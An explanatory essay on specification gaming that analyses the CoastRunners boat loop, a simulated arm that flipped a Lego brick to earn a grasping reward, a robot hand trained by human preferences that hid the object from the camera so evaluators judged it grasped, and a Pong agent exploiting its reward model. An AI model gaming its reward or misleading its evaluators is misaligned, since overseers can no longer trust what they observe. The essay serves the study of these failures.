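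Researchers have also turned the boat into a small test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a square track, and earns 3 points each time it enters one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. It can earn the same reward by stepping on and off a single tile. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which still uses this track, also specifies that the agent loses 1 point per move. Stepping onto an arrow tile and off again therefore earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. On the original track, arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so two moves in the right direction also earn 1 point. The two behaviours are thus rewarded equally, whereas in CoastRunners the loop scored higher. An agent trained on this reward still finds the exploit by itself. The 2026 experiment needed well-behaved agents as a starting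 point, so the researchers had to train them on a separate measure of progress around the track.

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei suggested three ways to avoid such failures. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought that very little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They warned that this last approach could also fail, because an agent that had played many games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as harmless where the stakes were higher. They did not report trying any of the three on CoastRunners.

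## The flipped Lego brick and the hand that seemed to grasp

The last two cases date from 2017 and involve simulated robots learning to pick something up. In the Lego case, researchers at DeepMind wrote the reward by hand. In the other, the reward came from a model trained on people's choices between short clips of a robot hand.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They worked entirely in simulation, but modelled the arm closely on a real one in their laboratory and hoped to train real robots the same way. The arm had six joints and a gripper with three fingers. Every 50 milliseconds, the policy received the positions of the arm, the fingers and both bricks, and set the speed of each joint. Each attempt lasted 150 of these steps, or 7.5 seconds.

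### Rewards for each stage of the stack

The simplest reward for this task is 1 for every step in which one brick sits on the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing from it, because random movements almost never produce a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for the earlier stages. One version gives the agent, at each step:

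- 1 if the first brick is stacked on the second
- 0.25 if it is not, but the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which counts as grasping it
- 0.125 if neither is true, but the gripper is close to the first brick
- 0 otherwise

The fullest version also rewards partial progress. For example, while the arm holds the brick, the reward is 0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(*wd*)), where *d* is the brick's distance from its place on the other brick and *w* is a constant. The reward rises from about 0.25 when the brick is far away to 0.5 as it reaches its place.

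With an extra reward only for grasping, agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but they still did not learn to stack. When both bricks started on the table, agents learned the whole task only with the fullest version of the reward. The final stacking policies succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### Why turning the brick over earned a reward

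The paper mentions the flip in one clause, in a list of three failures that the researchers met while designing the rewards. Some agents learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. Others held on to the brick because they would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began, presumably when they lowered the brick into place. In the third failure, an agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick".

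The grasping reward is based on the brick's height, not on whether the fingers are around it. This assumes that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on where the program measures the height from.

A Duplo brick has studs on top and an open underside. When it stands normally on the table, the underside is at height zero, and lifting the brick by 3 cm raises the underside by 3 cm, so the underside's height looks like a good measure of lifting. But if the arm turns the brick over, the brick rests on its studs with its underside a full brick's height above the table. If that height exceeds the threshold, the agent earns the grasping reward without grasping anything. Measuring the height of the brick's centre would have avoided this, since the centre is at roughly the same height either way up.

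Popov and colleagues do not publish the values used in the faulty version or say how many agents flipped the brick. Those values probably differed from the published ones. A real Duplo brick is about 2.4 cm tall, including its studs, so turning it over would not raise its underside to 3 cm. The researchers may have used a lower threshold at that stage, a larger simulated brick or a different reference point.

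### A trap on the way to stacking

With the published rewards, flipping would not have been the best strategy. An agent that flipped the brick immediately and left it there would earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 over an attempt. The extra reward for bringing the brick close to its place could raise this to at most 0.5 × 150 = 75. Policies that reliably stack the bricks average more than 100. For instance, an agent that finishes the stack by step 50 earns 1 for each of the remaining 100 steps. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling in the lagoon earned more than finishing the race.

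An agent can still get stuck on flipping, because flipping is much easier to learn. Suppose an agent that tries to stack succeeds one time in four, earning 100 for a success and nothing for a failure. It averages 25, less than the 37.5 it would earn by flipping every time. Stacking is better only if it succeeds more than 37.5% of the time, and an agent that has settled into flipping gets little of the practice it would need to reach that level.

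Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on which part of the reward you consider. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) uses the term "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one. He regards this as the exception and says agents much more often get stuck on a poor solution because they have not explored enough. One of his examples is a simulated two-legged robot that was rewarded for forward speed and ended up moving on its back.

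If the faulty version used similar amounts, the flip would not meet Irpan's definition, because stacking would have earned more. It would still game the grasping reward, which the Lego agent collected without grasping the brick, whereas Irpan's robot was at least moving forward, as its reward required. Krakovna's post *specification gaming examples in ai* excludes solutions that are "just suboptimal", but this difference seems enough to keep the flip on her list, provided that the entry makes clear which reward the agent exploited.

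Popov and colleagues also trained agents without any shaping rewards. They began each attempt at a random point along the path of a policy that could already stack, so some attempts started with the task nearly done. The simple reward for a finished stack was then enough for every agent to learn a robust policy within a million steps. This method removes the grasping reward that the flip exploited, but it requires a policy that can already do the task or a person who can demonstrate it.

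### How the flip became a standard example

The familiar version of the story has a red brick, a blue brick and a reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face. Neither the colours nor the bottom face appears in the text of the 2017 paper. The colours match a clip credited to the paper in the DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues. In the clip, the arm turns over a red brick with a blue one nearby. Irpan's February 2018 essay includes both the colours and the bottom face. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of Krakovna's list, credits Irpan and links to the paper's video at 27 seconds.

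The DeepMind post says the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face "when it is not touching the block", a condition that neither Irpan nor the list includes. The condition may be a loose paraphrase of the paper's formula, which gives the grasping reward only while the bricks are not stacked. The post's wording also makes the reward sound proportional to height, but the published grasping reward is a fixed amount above a threshold, as the list correctly states.

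Irpan writes that the researchers "got it to work". The list and the DeepMind post both omit this, and the post says that the agent flipped the brick instead of picking it up and stacking it. A reader could easily conclude that the experiment ended there, but the flip was a problem during development, and the final policies nearly always succeeded.

Krakovna and colleagues also use the brick to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. The brick would be a better example of a bad shaping reward than the boat they use, because the faulty reward was for an intermediate step. The reward for a finished stack was separate, and Popov and colleagues report no problem with it.

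Still, the DeepMind post fairly notes that a full description of the final stack would require the top face of the red brick to be above its bottom face. The published test for a stack checks only the position of the first brick's centre relative to the second brick. An upside-down brick might still fail this test because its studs would hold it too high, but that depends on a tolerance the paper does not give.

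### How people's choices become a reward

Anyone watching the arm flip the brick could have seen that it was not holding it. This is the attraction of using human judgement, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a practical way to do so. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

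1. The agent acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also declare a tie or say that the clips are impossible to compare.
3. The reward model learns to predict the choices that people have made so far.

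The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Let *R*₁ be the total for the first clip and *R*₂ the total for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, about 73% if the first is higher by 1, and about 95% if the first is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

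The training procedure gives each comparison a penalty equal to −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose the model gave the first clip a 73% chance. The penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose that clip and about 1.31 if they didn't. The procedure adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, so that an occasional slip would not distort the model too much. They trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed.

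The method needs little human effort. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same task, which produced a less elegant backflip.

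### The hand in front of the camera

The grasping hand appears in the same OpenAI post, published on 13 June 2017. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The illusion works because a single camera gives little information about depth. A hand well in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand holding it. People often judge depth by moving their heads or comparing the views from their two eyes, but neither helps with a flat video from a fixed camera.

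Under the preference formula, if evaluators prefer an apparent grasp to an empty hand 90% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices will give the apparent grasp a total reward about 2.2 higher, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If they cannot distinguish an apparent grasp from a real one and choose each half the time, the model will give both the same total. The agent then gets no extra reward for learning the real grasp, which requires it to control its fingers and touch the ball, instead of just holding its hand in the right place.

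OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge. If evaluators in the invented example could now recognise the real grasp 90% of the time, the model would learn to score it about 2.2 higher than the fake one. In the post, OpenAI does not say how many comparisons the experiment used, how many runs produced the illusion or how well the hand grasped afterwards.

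People usually cite Christiano and colleagues' paper for the grasping hand, but neither the NeurIPS conference version nor the longer version with appendices mentions it. The paper's eight standard robot tasks include running, swimming, balancing a pole and moving an arm towards a target, but not grasping. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the joint work, does not mention the hand either. Krakovna and colleagues credit the clip to the paper, and the list also names the paper as the original source, although the list's link leads to OpenAI's post. The mistake is understandable, since Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were authors of both the paper and the post.

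The paper shows that Christiano and colleagues considered what evaluators can see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see those forces. They also told evaluators to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events that they actually saw. This instruction is sensible, but it does not help when the video itself is misleading.

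### Did the hand mean to fool anyone?

OpenAI's post says agents can adopt policies that "trick the evaluators". Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool" the evaluator, and the entry in the list says the hand "pretends to grasp" the object to trick the person.

"Fool" fairly describes the effect, in the way that a stick insect fools a bird, but "pretends" suggests that the agent could tell a real grasp from an apparent one and chose the apparent one because of how it would look. The training method doesn't require this. An untrained hand moves more or less at random and will sometimes pass in front of the ball. If evaluators prefer those clips, the reward model learns to score them highly, and reinforcement learning makes the movement more common. The agent needs no information about the evaluator or the camera.

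Moving the camera after training would have been one way to test what the agent had learned. If the hand had stayed where it was, the illusion would have disappeared, which would have shown that the agent had only learned to put its hand in a particular place. OpenAI reports no such test, and its account gives no reason to assume that the agent had learned anything more.

### The endless games of Pong

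The paper gives its own example from the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model that learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

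They explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so it reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips. The reward model then captures only part of the real objective. Leike and colleagues add that the model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and they say the Pong agent hacked its reward function.

Leike and colleagues describe the problem as one that occurs when human feedback stops early, but the comparisons in this experiment came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher real score. The comparisons were therefore correct, and the error arose when the reward model generalized from them to new situations. According to the list's separate entry for Pong, the ball going back and forth fooled the "reward predictor", another name for the reward model.

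The two failures need different remedies. For Pong, Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model also learns from the agent's later behaviour. More comparisons alone would probably not have corrected the hand's behaviour, because evaluators shown the same misleading picture would have kept making the same mistake.
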